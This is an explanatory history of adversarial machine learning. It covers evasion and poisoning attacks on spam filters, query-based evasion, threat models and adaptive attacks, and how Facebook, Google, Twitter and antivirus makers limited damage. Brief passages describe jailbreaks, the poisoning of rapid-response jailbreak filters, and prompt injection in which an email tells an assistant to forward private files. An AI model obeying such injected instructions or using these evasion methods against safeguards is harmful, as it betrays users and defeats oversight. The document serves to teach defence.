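# Twenty Years of Defending Machine Learning Against Attackers: Adversarial Robustness and the Practice of Limiting Damage

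## Attacks on learning systems and the ways to defend against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such a program, called a model, learns from examples, such as emails that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples, and the operator then uses the model on new cases. Companies use models to filter mail, detect malicious software, check faces against identity documents and, more recently, run chatbots and software assistants, and in each of these uses someone gains when the model makes a mistake.

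*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, dates the earliest research to 2004, with spam filters as the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024 alone. It also contrasts the field with cryptography, where researchers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, so defenders mostly adopt methods that appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

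### How a classifier decides

Many of the models under attack are classifiers, which sort inputs into groups. A classifier computes a numerical score for each input and compares it with a fixed threshold. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a keynote lecture that reuses the survey's title, describes an attack on a toy spam filter that adds up the weights of the words in a message. The weights include +2 for "start", +1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", and −4 for "campus". An email with the first five words scores 6, above the threshold of 0, and goes to the spam folder. The spammer then misspells "start" and "bang", so that the filter no longer recognises them, and adds "campus". The score drops to 3 − 4 = −1, and the email reaches the inbox, still readable.

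A neural network computes its score in a far more complicated way, with up to billions of parameters, but a network that filters spam still ends by comparing a number with a threshold. The operator chooses that threshold. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a course for programmers, a model gives one email a 0.99 probability of being spam and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. A lower threshold misses less spam but flags more legitimate mail, so for a given model the operator can only trade one error for the other. The share of legitimate inputs that a detector flags is its false positive rate.

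Even a small false positive rate can do harm when spam is rare. Suppose that 0.01% of messages are spam, a figure that Google's page uses. A million messages then contain 100 spam emails and 999,900 legitimate ones, and a filter with a 1% false positive rate misfiles about 10,000 legitimate emails to catch, at best, 100 spam emails. Attackers edit malicious messages to lower their scores into the range typical of legitimate mail. If a defender lowers the threshold to catch them, the filter also misfiles more legitimate mail.

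### What an attacker can do

The spammer's trick is an evasion attack, a change to an input that makes a trained model give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The best-known ones are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some attackers want the model to fail generally, while others plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers an error whenever it appears in an input. Attackers can often tamper with training data because developers collect much of it from the open internet and many filters learn from user reports.

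Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so a threat model specifies in advance what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show the defence's claims to be false. Threat models differ between applications. A malware writer wants a harmful program to pass as harmless, and can alter the program only in ways that leave it working. For images, researchers usually limit how much the attacker can change the picture. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker may use any x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is a small number. Often D is the largest change to any single pixel.

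Robustness is how well a model keeps giving right answers when an attacker chooses the inputs. Under a budget of this kind, one can define it exactly by taking the most damaging change the budget allows for each test input, then averaging the model's errors over all inputs. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Testers usually can't compute the worst case exactly. They run the attacks they have, and a stronger one may exist even if those fail, so measured robustness tends to be higher than the model's true robustness.

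Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like most outsiders using a commercial service. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target.

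Keeping a defence secret gives little protection. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, as with an encryption key, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

This leads to the adaptive attack, an idea central to most of the later history. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the test starts again. Results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence mean very little because, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020)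 puts it, "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". The same paper warns that if an adaptive attack does no better than one made without knowledge of the defence, the testers probably designed the adaptive attack badly.

### Four kinds of defence

The most direct defence is to make the model more robust. Developers can use adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, or methods that mathematically guarantee robustness to input changes up to a certain size. Vassilev and colleagues count these among the few approaches that have withstood strong attacks, but note that some reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and others require heavy computation.

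Detection leaves the model as it is and tries to notice the attack. Florian Tramèr, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), proved that flagging a doctored picture is not much easier than naming correctly what it shows. Suppose a detector and classifier together cope with every change up to size ε, so that on each altered input either the detector raises the alarm or the classifier is right. If an attacker changes an input by at most ε/2, we can search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for a point that the detector accepts. The search succeeds because the detector accepts the clean original. Any point it finds lies within ε of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. A good detector thus yields a robust classifier for changes half as large, though one far too slow to use. By this argument, a published detector with a claimed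 75% success against changes of size 2.9 implied a 75% robust classifier at 1.45, which would have been a remarkable breakthrough. More likely, its designers had tested it against too few attacks.

The proof covers a detector that examines one input at a time, but an operator can see much more. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the model thoroughly. Failed attempts are evidence of an attack, and a system can stop answering after several of them. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls defences that track a series of queries a necessary complement to a hardened model, at least against attackers who work only from the model's final answers. Victims also alert defenders by reporting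 spam and stolen accounts.

The defender's next step is to respond, which can mean blocking a message, demanding fresh proof of identity, disabling an account or updating a filter. Evtimov and colleagues recommend keeping the filter separate from the model it protects, because updating the model can disrupt other software that depends on its outputs, while a separate filter can be patched quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to language models. It proposes watching for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer forbids, and training a filter to block the whole family of similar prompts after seeing a few examples. Responding this quickly creates a new vulnerability. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes attackers slipping crafted examples into such a system, which then turns each one into hundreds of poisoned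 training examples.

The remaining defence is to accept that some attacks will get through and limit the damage they can do. For example, an assistant built on a language model might read a user's email and also be able to send messages. A stranger's email may contain hidden instructions to forward private files, an attack called prompt injection. If the part of the system that reads strangers' mail cannot send anything, it cannot forward the files even if it is deceived. Vassilev and colleagues suggest similar designs, in which several models have different permissions, because current defences against prompt injection do not offer full protection.

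### What an attack costs

A simple identity shows how the four defences relate. It is an illustration with invented figures and does not describe any real attack:

**damage = attempts per hour × success rate × harm per success × hours to containment**

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Containment is the moment the attack stops doing harm, so the hours to containment include the time needed to notice the attack and to stop it. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts an hour, 2% of them succeed, each success costs $1, and the defenders take two days to contain the attack.

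| Case | Success rate | Harm per success | Hours to containment | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | $1 | 48 | $9,600 |
| More robust model | 1% | $1 | 48 | $4,800 |
| Tighter limits on each success | 2% | $0.25 | 48 | $2,400 |
| Faster detection and response | 2% | $1 | 4 | $800 |

The developers would have to cut the success rate twelvefold, to about 0.17%, to match the last row through robustness alone. This calculation doesn't show whether that is harder than cutting the response time from two days to four hours. It does show that a defender can work on either the success rate or the response time, and that a model which still fails 2% of the time may be good enough if the rest of the system is quick. Workable robustness means enough resistance that detection and response can handle the attacks that still succeed.

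The identity's worst simplification is the fixed success rate. Attackers learn which attempts got through and make more like them. If the rate doubles every twelve hours, from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16%, the two-day attack costs $36,000 instead of $9,600. Starting with a model twice as robust reduces the loss only to $18,000, while containing the attack in four hours still limits it to $800. The number of attempts can also rise. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), an account of the company's defences by its own engineers, plots a phishing attack that began with a small set of accounts and used each newly stolen account to send more messages. Volume rose hour after hour until the system detected the attack in hour 8.

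Adaptation also hurts a defender who responds quickly, because a contained attacker can return with a variant. Twelve rounds at $800 each add up to $9,600 again. Stein and colleagues describe a cycle of attack, detection, defence and mutation. They tried to lengthen the last two stages, partly by hiding their responses from the attacker and partly by relying on signals that are expensive to change, such as network addresses rather than wording. A more robust model can also help if it makes each new variant slower or more expensive to find. Evtimov and colleagues argue that security in general should aim to make an attack cost more than it earns, since perfect protection is usually impossible. A success rate low enough to make attacks unprofitable may also reduce the number of attempts, but the identity cannot express this effect because its four terms are independent.

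It also leaves out the harm that a defence does to legitimate users. A hasty filter blocks more innocent people, and the engineers at Facebook openly accepted that trade-off, preferring a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, on the same attack affecting 100,000. The sum also assumes that harm comes in small, similar pieces and stops when the attack stops. But a poisoned model keeps misbehaving until somebody repairs it, an attack that nobody notices has no containment time, and some harms are unacceptable even if the attack succeeds only once.

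Researchers who work on defenses are fairly pessimistic about robustness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, write that even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They say newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Biggio likewise spoke in 2025 of "still small progress after 20+ years", though he thought that securing the model itself may help where inputs are simple and attackers constrained. Rando and colleagues also worry about relying on layers of filters and secrecy instead. They agree that these measures protect users, but say they make a system so opaque that outsiders can no longer test it properly, and that it may appear safe while researchers understand it less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*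 (2026) still names lowering attack success rates as the main challenge for robustness research, and calls for clearer guidance on when evidence about robustness should lead a developer to add other safeguards.

The history since the early 2000s is relevant to both parts of that disagreement. It shows how far two decades of research reduced the success rate, and why the teams with the longest experience of real attackers put so much effort into the other terms.

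## Spam filters and the first attacks on learned models, 2002–2010

Spam filters that learn from examples became popular after 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published an essay called "A Plan for Spam". Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, although spammers had begun to write messages to get past such filters. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, already called learning filters the standard. But Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that most filter authors, himself included, had expected adaptive filters to handle the fight against spammers for them. Instead, they were again having to respond to spammers' new tactics themselves.

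### Bad words and good words

Most of the new filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight:

**weight = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]**

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and compares the total with a threshold. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam or within legitimate mail, one word's presence gives no information about the others.

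The toy filter in Biggio's keynote scores an email by adding the weights of its words. If the weights are logarithms to base 2, the +2 for "start" means the word is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the −4 for "campus" means the word is sixteen times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The spammer in the example made three changes to lower the score from 6 to −1, but two would have been enough. Adding "campus" and "university" (−3) to the original email gives 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 without any misspelling. No single change is enough, since the best one leaves a score of 2.

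Graham pointed out that the only two ways past such a filter are to use fewer bad words or more good ones, and spammers tried both. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on a conference talk at MIT, gives "V1agra" and "V i a g r a" as examples of words that people recognise and a simple filter misses. A misspelling helps only until the filter has trained on it. After that, it may be stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because hardly anyone but spammers writes it.

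Good words seemed harder to find. Graham had argued in December 2002 that the best ones are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work, which a spammer has no way of knowing. In 2004, Graham-Cumming tested whether a spammer could find good words anyway, using POPFile, a filter he had written (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then added a web bug to each message, a remote image that showed the sender whether the message had arrived, and used the results to train a second filter on the same random words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single mailbox, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter.

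Those words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion from 2004, guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The words worked on Graham-Cumming's mail and probably on few other people's, so a spammer would have to send thousands more messages to attack the next victim. Blocking remote images stopped the attack completely. The same contributor had occasionally seen an easier trick, in which the spammer fills the spam with the victim's own vocabulary by replying to something the victim has posted in public and quoting it in full. This still takes far more effort than sending one email to millions of addresses.

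Graham was therefore roughly right about filters that each user trains on their own mail. But the large mail services could train one filter for everybody, and then a single list of good words might get spam into millions of mailboxes.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs and gains. The spammer pays for every change to a message, for instance because a rewritten advertisement sells less, and gains something if the message arrives. Call the amount by which a message exceeds the threshold its gap. The spammer's best plan is then:

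**minimise the total cost of the changes, so that the total fall in score ≥ gap**

The spammer leaves the message alone if the cheapest disguise costs more than a delivered message is worth. Finding the cheapest disguise is computationally hard in general, but a good approximation is quick to compute. When every added word costs the same, the spammer adds the most effective words first.

The filter can answer by working backwards. For an incoming email x′, it considers every spam message x that an optimal spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

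**P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x that the spammer would turn into x′**

An email that barely passes the filter and contains several of its strongest good words now looks suspicious, because many disguised spams would look like it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 and misfiled no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

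The new filter had large advantages in this test. It was given the spammer's costs, and its training data were clean. The spammer did not know that the filter had changed, so this was not an adaptive attack in the later sense. The formula also implies that the new filter would deliver some blatant spam, because an optimal spammer would have disguised it before sending.

The researchers also had both sides play repeated rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest decisions. The anticipating filter did better than an ordinary one in every round, but in the word-adding game its performance kept alternating between two levels. Good words lost their value once spammers had used them heavily. Spammers then dropped those words until they became good again, and then went back to using them.

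### How many queries an evasion takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can learn more only by sending test messages. Let a(x) be the cost of sending message x instead of the spammer's ideal message. In the simplest case this is the number of words changed. They define the minimal adversarial cost as:

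**MAC = the smallest a(x) among all messages x that the filter delivers**

In the toy example the MAC is 2. Lowd and Meek then ask whether an attacker can get within some factor k of the MAC using only polynomially many queries. This limit rules out trying every combination of words, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

For filters that add up word weights, they proved that an attacker can always evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the ideal spam, the message the attacker most wants to send, if all changes count equally. The method starts from a message that the filter delivers, which usually differs greatly from the ideal spam. The attacker undoes every unnecessary change, then replaces pairs of changes with a single different change wherever possible, and stops when neither step can improve the message. If an evasion with fewer than half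 as many changes still existed, its most useful change would lower the spam score by more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the attacker would already have found that replacement.

The attacker never has to reconstruct the filter. That matters because Lowd and Meek also proved that merely deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Evasion was easier than understanding the model. (Attackers of nonlinear models later searched by following the model's gradient.)

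They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries per attack ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. At least half of the successful attacks changed no more than 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The search failed at the start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because no exchange of words in the email's body changed the filter's classification.

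Even 9,000 queries is a lot of work for one message, so a spammer would rather have a list of words that works on many. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. It compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail.

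| How the attacker finds good words | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public text with known spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words until enough good ones turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since so much spam already contained them. But an attacker could find useful words without querying the filter, by picking words common in news articles or online discussions and rare in spam.

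The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false positive rate. But it was much easier to beat with queries, because it put very large weights on some words. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with smaller weights, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. This was an early case of a more accurate model being less robust.

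Whether an attack was worthwhile depended on how many people the filter protected. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to find a list of words that would get 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter protecting 1,000 accounts.

They doubted that most defences would work. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in plausible paragraphs copied from the internet. It could give random wrong answers, but the attacker could repeat each test and average the results, and ordinary users would suffer from the errors. Only frequent retraining worked. In their experiment, attacks that added up to 100 words cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

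In this test the attacker kept using words that had worked against the old filter, so the result does not show that a retrained filter could withstand a new search for words. Lowd and Meek said they were assuming, and hoping, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They concluded that "if we cannot prevent attacks, we can still seek to limit their impact."

### Poisoning the training mail

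Retraining has its own weakness, because the filter learns from mail that spammers send. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) included this problem in its classification of attacks, which later researchers used widely. The classification describes each attack by its influence on training, its purpose and its target.

A causative attack, which most people now call poisoning, alters the training data. An exploratory attack probes the finished model without affecting training. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. An attack can also be targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate. For example, adding good words to get any spam delivered is an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on integrity.

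Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much poisoning a very simple detector could absorb. The detector accepts everything within a fixed distance R of the average of its training data, and then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can keep submitting points just inside the boundary, so that the average slowly moves towards something the detector ought to reject. If the detector starts with N ordinary points and afterwards receives only the attacker's, moving the average by D times R requires at least

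**N × (e^D − 1) attack points.**

If the model starts with 1,000 ordinary points, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the average by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. This exponential growth in the number of points needed favours the defender, but the paper warns that gradual attacks may be hard to notice. It recommends checking a retrained model against a test set of known intrusions, since detecting an attack is useful even when the defender cannot prevent it.

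In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, which recipients correctly label as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure", enough that most users would have been better off without the filter.

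The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each of these emails contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussions. When they made up 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. An operator who checked message sizes might have noticed the attack.

In a more selective version, the attacker tried to hide one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by guessing some of its words and sending spam that contained them. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 ordinary ones, just under 6% of the total, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. The test used only 20 target emails, so the 60% figure is rough.

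Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before training on a message, the system trains small filters with and without it, and discards the message if it makes them noticeably worse at recognising legitimate mail. In a small trial this caught every email from the vocabulary attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It could not recognise the emails aimed at a single target, because they affected only the filtering of a message that had not yet arrived.

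Spammers seem to have shown little interest in these attacks. Mason (2008) noted in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that a 2004 report had already described a very similar attack, and said he had not seen spammers using it. Graham-Cumming had tried a different kind of poisoning, flooding a filter with one-word spams to dilute the weights of real spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

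### What the operators did

Companies that ran large mail services had to deal with spam every day, whether or not researchers had found a robust filter, and individual mistakes mattered little to them. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) make the same point about spam filters today in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They say that a missed email usually calls for a small addition to the training data, whereas an easily repeated way to evade the filter may require changing the system.

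Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, describe how Google handled the problem. A phishing campaign could change its wording and source every hour, so the learning system had to update continuously from a few examples. Large platforms later added ways to deploy new rules very quickly. Many of the training examples came from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". These reports were valuable but incomplete. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, and the system treated every unreported copy as legitimate, most copies would be mislabeled. The engineers selected training messages using rules of thumb meant to reduce this problem.

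Defenders also tried to tell spammers as little as possible. Graham-Cumming had argued that removing all feedback, such as remote images and delivery errors, defeats attacks that depend on it. A public webmail service can't remove all feedback, because a spammer can open an account and check which messages arrive, but Google could still hide the scores. Sorting the spam folder by score would have helped users find misfiled mail, but Taylor and colleagues warned that it would also help spammers testing their messages.

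Google's other important measure was to score the internet domain an email came from, as Taylor (2006) describes in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*. The system first authenticated the domain with SPF and DomainKeys, which check that a message really comes from the domain it names. According to a summary by Metro (2007), *Gmail's spam filtering*, the score ran from 0% for a domain that sent only spam to 100% for one that sent none, based on user reports and on how the system had classified earlier mail. Mail from domains below about 5% went to the spam folder, mail from domains above about 80% went to the inbox, and only the rest went to a statistical filter. Most domains scored near one end or the other, so adding good words made no difference for much of the mail.

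The system could authenticate about 74% of legitimate mail but only 40% of spam, and Metro noticed that the paper did not explain what happened to the rest. The approach still spread, and by 2009 most large service providers used sender reputation, according to MAAWG (2009), an industry group working against email abuse.

These measures create very different amounts of work for the spammer. Changing the words in an email takes almost no effort. Retraining the filter doesn't change that, but it makes a list of good words outdated, so the spammer may have to repeat thousands of test queries. User reports are harder to avoid because rewording an advertisement doesn't make people want it, although some users mislabel mail by accident or on purpose.

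A good reputation was the hardest thing for a spammer to fake, because a domain earns it by sending mail that people want and loses it when recipients report spam. Spammers also could not gain much by authenticating their own domains. The trade magazine eWeek argued that this would help defenders by giving reputation services a reliable identity to track.

Spammers found it easier to exploit the good reputation of free email services. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers opened thousands of accounts at these services, whose messages passed authentication and came from trusted domains. The services required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, so the spammers paid people to solve the puzzles or tricked them into doing it. Email providers now had to block outgoing spam as well as incoming spam. Taylor and colleagues considered outgoing spam harder to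 stop, because a provider often never learns whether the recipient treated a message as spam.

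## How platforms and antivirus makers worked against persistent attackers, 2008–2019

Spammers had learned to exploit the good reputation of webmail services by opening accounts there. The problem was worse on social networks, where nearly all abuse came from accounts. On Facebook, Stein and colleagues traced the abuse to stolen accounts, fake accounts, and real users who bothered others, such as by sending friend requests to strangers. Facebook returned stolen accounts to their owners, deleted fake ones, and taught the real users to use the site differently. Attackers valued stolen accounts most, because people trust messages from their friends.

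### Facebook's cycle of attack and defence

Facebook's engineers defined the four phases of their attack cycle by what each side had noticed. During Attack, nobody at Facebook has noticed the attack. During Detect, the engineers know about it but are still preparing a response. Defence starts when the response works and lasts until the attacker notices. During Mutate, the attacker looks for a way around the response, and then the cycle begins again. The attacker does damage in the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and prolong the last two.

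User reports and software that searched for unusual patterns shortened the Attack phase, and tools for quickly building and deploying models shortened the Detect phase. To prolong the Defence phase, Facebook hid a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except that account, so an attacker who checked would think the messages were still getting through.

In one early campaign, phishers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines, and Facebook filtered them by their wording. The phishers broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then relied on spam reports and network addresses, and treated the odd formatting as a warning sign. The attackers had to use proxies and networks of hijacked computers to hide their addresses, and this campaign collapsed. But other phishers later logged in to stolen accounts through the same kinds of networks.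 This weakened the classifiers that used location, so choosing a signal that was hard to fake had helped only temporarily.

Malware on a user's own computer was harder to catch because its messages came from the user's usual address. CAPTCHAs didn't reliably stop it. The Koobface malware showed the puzzle to the computer's owner and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it, and many people solved it. User reports worked best. Facebook treated an account as infected when a simple classifier flagged many of its messages and many of the user's friends marked them as spam. Slides by Sullivan (2017) list other obstacles for attackers, such as blocking the login until the user had removed the malware or asking the user to identify a friend in photographs.

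In March 2011 the system checked about 25 billion actions a day, and up to 650,000 a second. When a user was waiting, it had to answer within 50 milliseconds. Learned classifiers supplied scores, and short handwritten rules, called policies, determined the response. One sample policy sends a message to the spam folder if it contains a link, the sender's fake-account score is above 0.41, and the link's bad-link score is above 0.74. Analysts could change the response, or restrict an unreliable classifier to the cases where it worked well, without any retraining. The engineers also wrote a small programming language for adding new signals while the system was running. Previously they had to change the code, test it and send it to thousands of machines.

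Simple signals, such as a count of how often a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds, while more complex records about links and network addresses took 5 to 10 seconds. The number of different people who had posted a link was calculated daily. The slower signals drew on more data and were harder for attackers to adapt to, which helped prolong the Mutate phase. The fast ones helped shorten the Attack phase.

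The Next Web article *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second* reported that a team of 30 people oversaw the system. According to Facebook, spam had fallen to less than 4% of messages and affected fewer than 0.5% of users. These figures don't measure how much of the improvement came from the system. Facebook could test a policy's effect by leaving a small "holdout" group of users unprotected for comparison, but Stein and colleagues describe this method without giving results. A team at the University of British Columbia ran a network of fake profiles and concluded that both users and the site's defences had difficulty recognising them.

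### Google's advertisements and the people who checked them

Facebook's engineers preferred a rough answer today to a more precise one tomorrow, but Google's advertising team felt it could not make the same trade-off. Sculley, Otey and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* that it was extremely harmful either to block an honest advertiser or to let through an ad for counterfeit goods, malware or a phishing site. The team therefore automated only the decisions its models could make with high confidence and sent difficult cases to human experts.

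A broad first model filtered out the great majority of ads, which were clearly harmless. More specialised models then checked for particular kinds of abuse. Because bad ads were so rare, the engineers trained some models on pairs of one bad ad and one good ad, so that they learned to score the bad ad higher. Compared with standard training, this raised the share of bad ads caught by up to 15% at a threshold strict enough for automatic blocking.

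The human experts decided hard cases, labelled training examples, looked for new tricks, and provided the data for measuring how well the whole system worked. More senior experts rechecked some of the labels. Google had tried cheaper crowdsourced workers, but their labels were not good enough. Because expert time was scarce, the engineers grouped ads by language, by whether they were new or recently blocked, and by how suspicious their model scores were, then sampled from every group. They could concentrate on the suspicious groups and still estimate the total amount of abuse, because they knew each group's sampling rate. By Google's measure, this made the experts' work 50% more effective and cut the time needed for unbiased measurements by a factor of ten.

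Experts could also write detection rules by hand. These accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall effect, but they could be in use minutes after a new kind of attack was discovered, and they were more precise than the engineers expected. A fixed rule stops working once attackers change their methods, so Google monitored each rule and removed those that no longer worked. It also tested every retrained model before release and watched for sudden changes in inputs, scores and decisions.

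Sculley and colleagues doubted that anyone could model determined attackers accurately enough to use Dalvi and colleagues' game-theoretic filter in practice. They thought human review gave some protection against the repeated-query search that Lowd and Meek had described, but they did not test this.

Their paper gives clear evidence that some methods worked better than others on Google's data. It doesn't show how many bad ads got through, because the engineers rescaled the accuracy curves to hide sensitive information. Google did publish the number of ads it refused, which rose from 56.7 million in 2010 to 134 million in 2011, according to ClickZ's *Google Removed 134 Million 'Bad' Ads in 2011*. The number of accounts it closed rose from 248,000 to 824,000 over the same period. Either better detection or more abuse could explain these increases.

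### Twitter's rules

Twitter could hide less from spammers. Its public programming interfaces gave them almost all the information available to its anti-spam systems, according to the company's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014). Twitter also had to show posts immediately, which left little time to check them.

BotMaker, Twitter's system of rules, therefore worked in stages. A component called Scarecrow checked each action before it took effect, and could reject it or demand a CAPTCHA. Another, Sniper, kept examining accounts and posts afterwards, using learned models that were too slow for the first check. Scheduled jobs looked for patterns over longer periods. Engineers could write a rule in a few lines, such as one that records an account for analysis if someone it mentioned blocks it within a day. Changes to a rule took effect in seconds, and Twitter's response time to a new attack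 fell from hours or days to minutes. Twitter's post about the system mentions engineers writing rules but no staff of reviewers like Google's.

Twitter reported that spam fell by 55% when it began checking actions before they took effect, and that a measure it used to track spam fell by 40% after BotMaker's launch. Both figures compare results before and after a change, with no group of users left on the old system. Twitter did not define the 40% measure, and its chart for the 55% drop covers only 30 days, which may have been too short for spammers to adapt. Splinter's *Why can't Twitter kill its bots?* later reported that spambots had continued to evolve.

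Blocking spammers even earlier, when they opened their accounts, had the same weakness. To learn how to recognise fake accounts, outside researchers bought thousands of them from spammers. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013), Twitter would have to go on buying accounts to keep such a filter up to date.

### Antivirus products and a public benchmark

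Unlike most spammers, malware writers could test their work in private. Traditional antivirus programs ran on the customer's computer, so an attacker could install a copy and keep changing a file until it got through. Criminals sold such testing as a service. Davis, who had trained malware detectors for about eight years, stressed in *Building security around ML* (2024) that ransomware authors are paid to get past such models and can afford many attempts. If each attempt costs c and a success is worth v, attacking is profitable unless the detector stops at least 1 − c/v of the attempts. When an attempt costs $1, the detector must stop two thirds of attempts if a success is worth $3, and 99.9% if it is worth $1,000.

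Antivirus makers responded partly by moving some of their models to their own servers. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes layers of models and automated analysis meant to detect new malware sooner after its release. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes how models on customers' machines and on the company's servers worked together against one campaign. The campaign tried to infect more than a thousand computers in its first 30 minutes, and Microsoft says its antivirus protected all of them. Microsoft chose to publicise this success, so the example provides little evidence of how often the layers failed.

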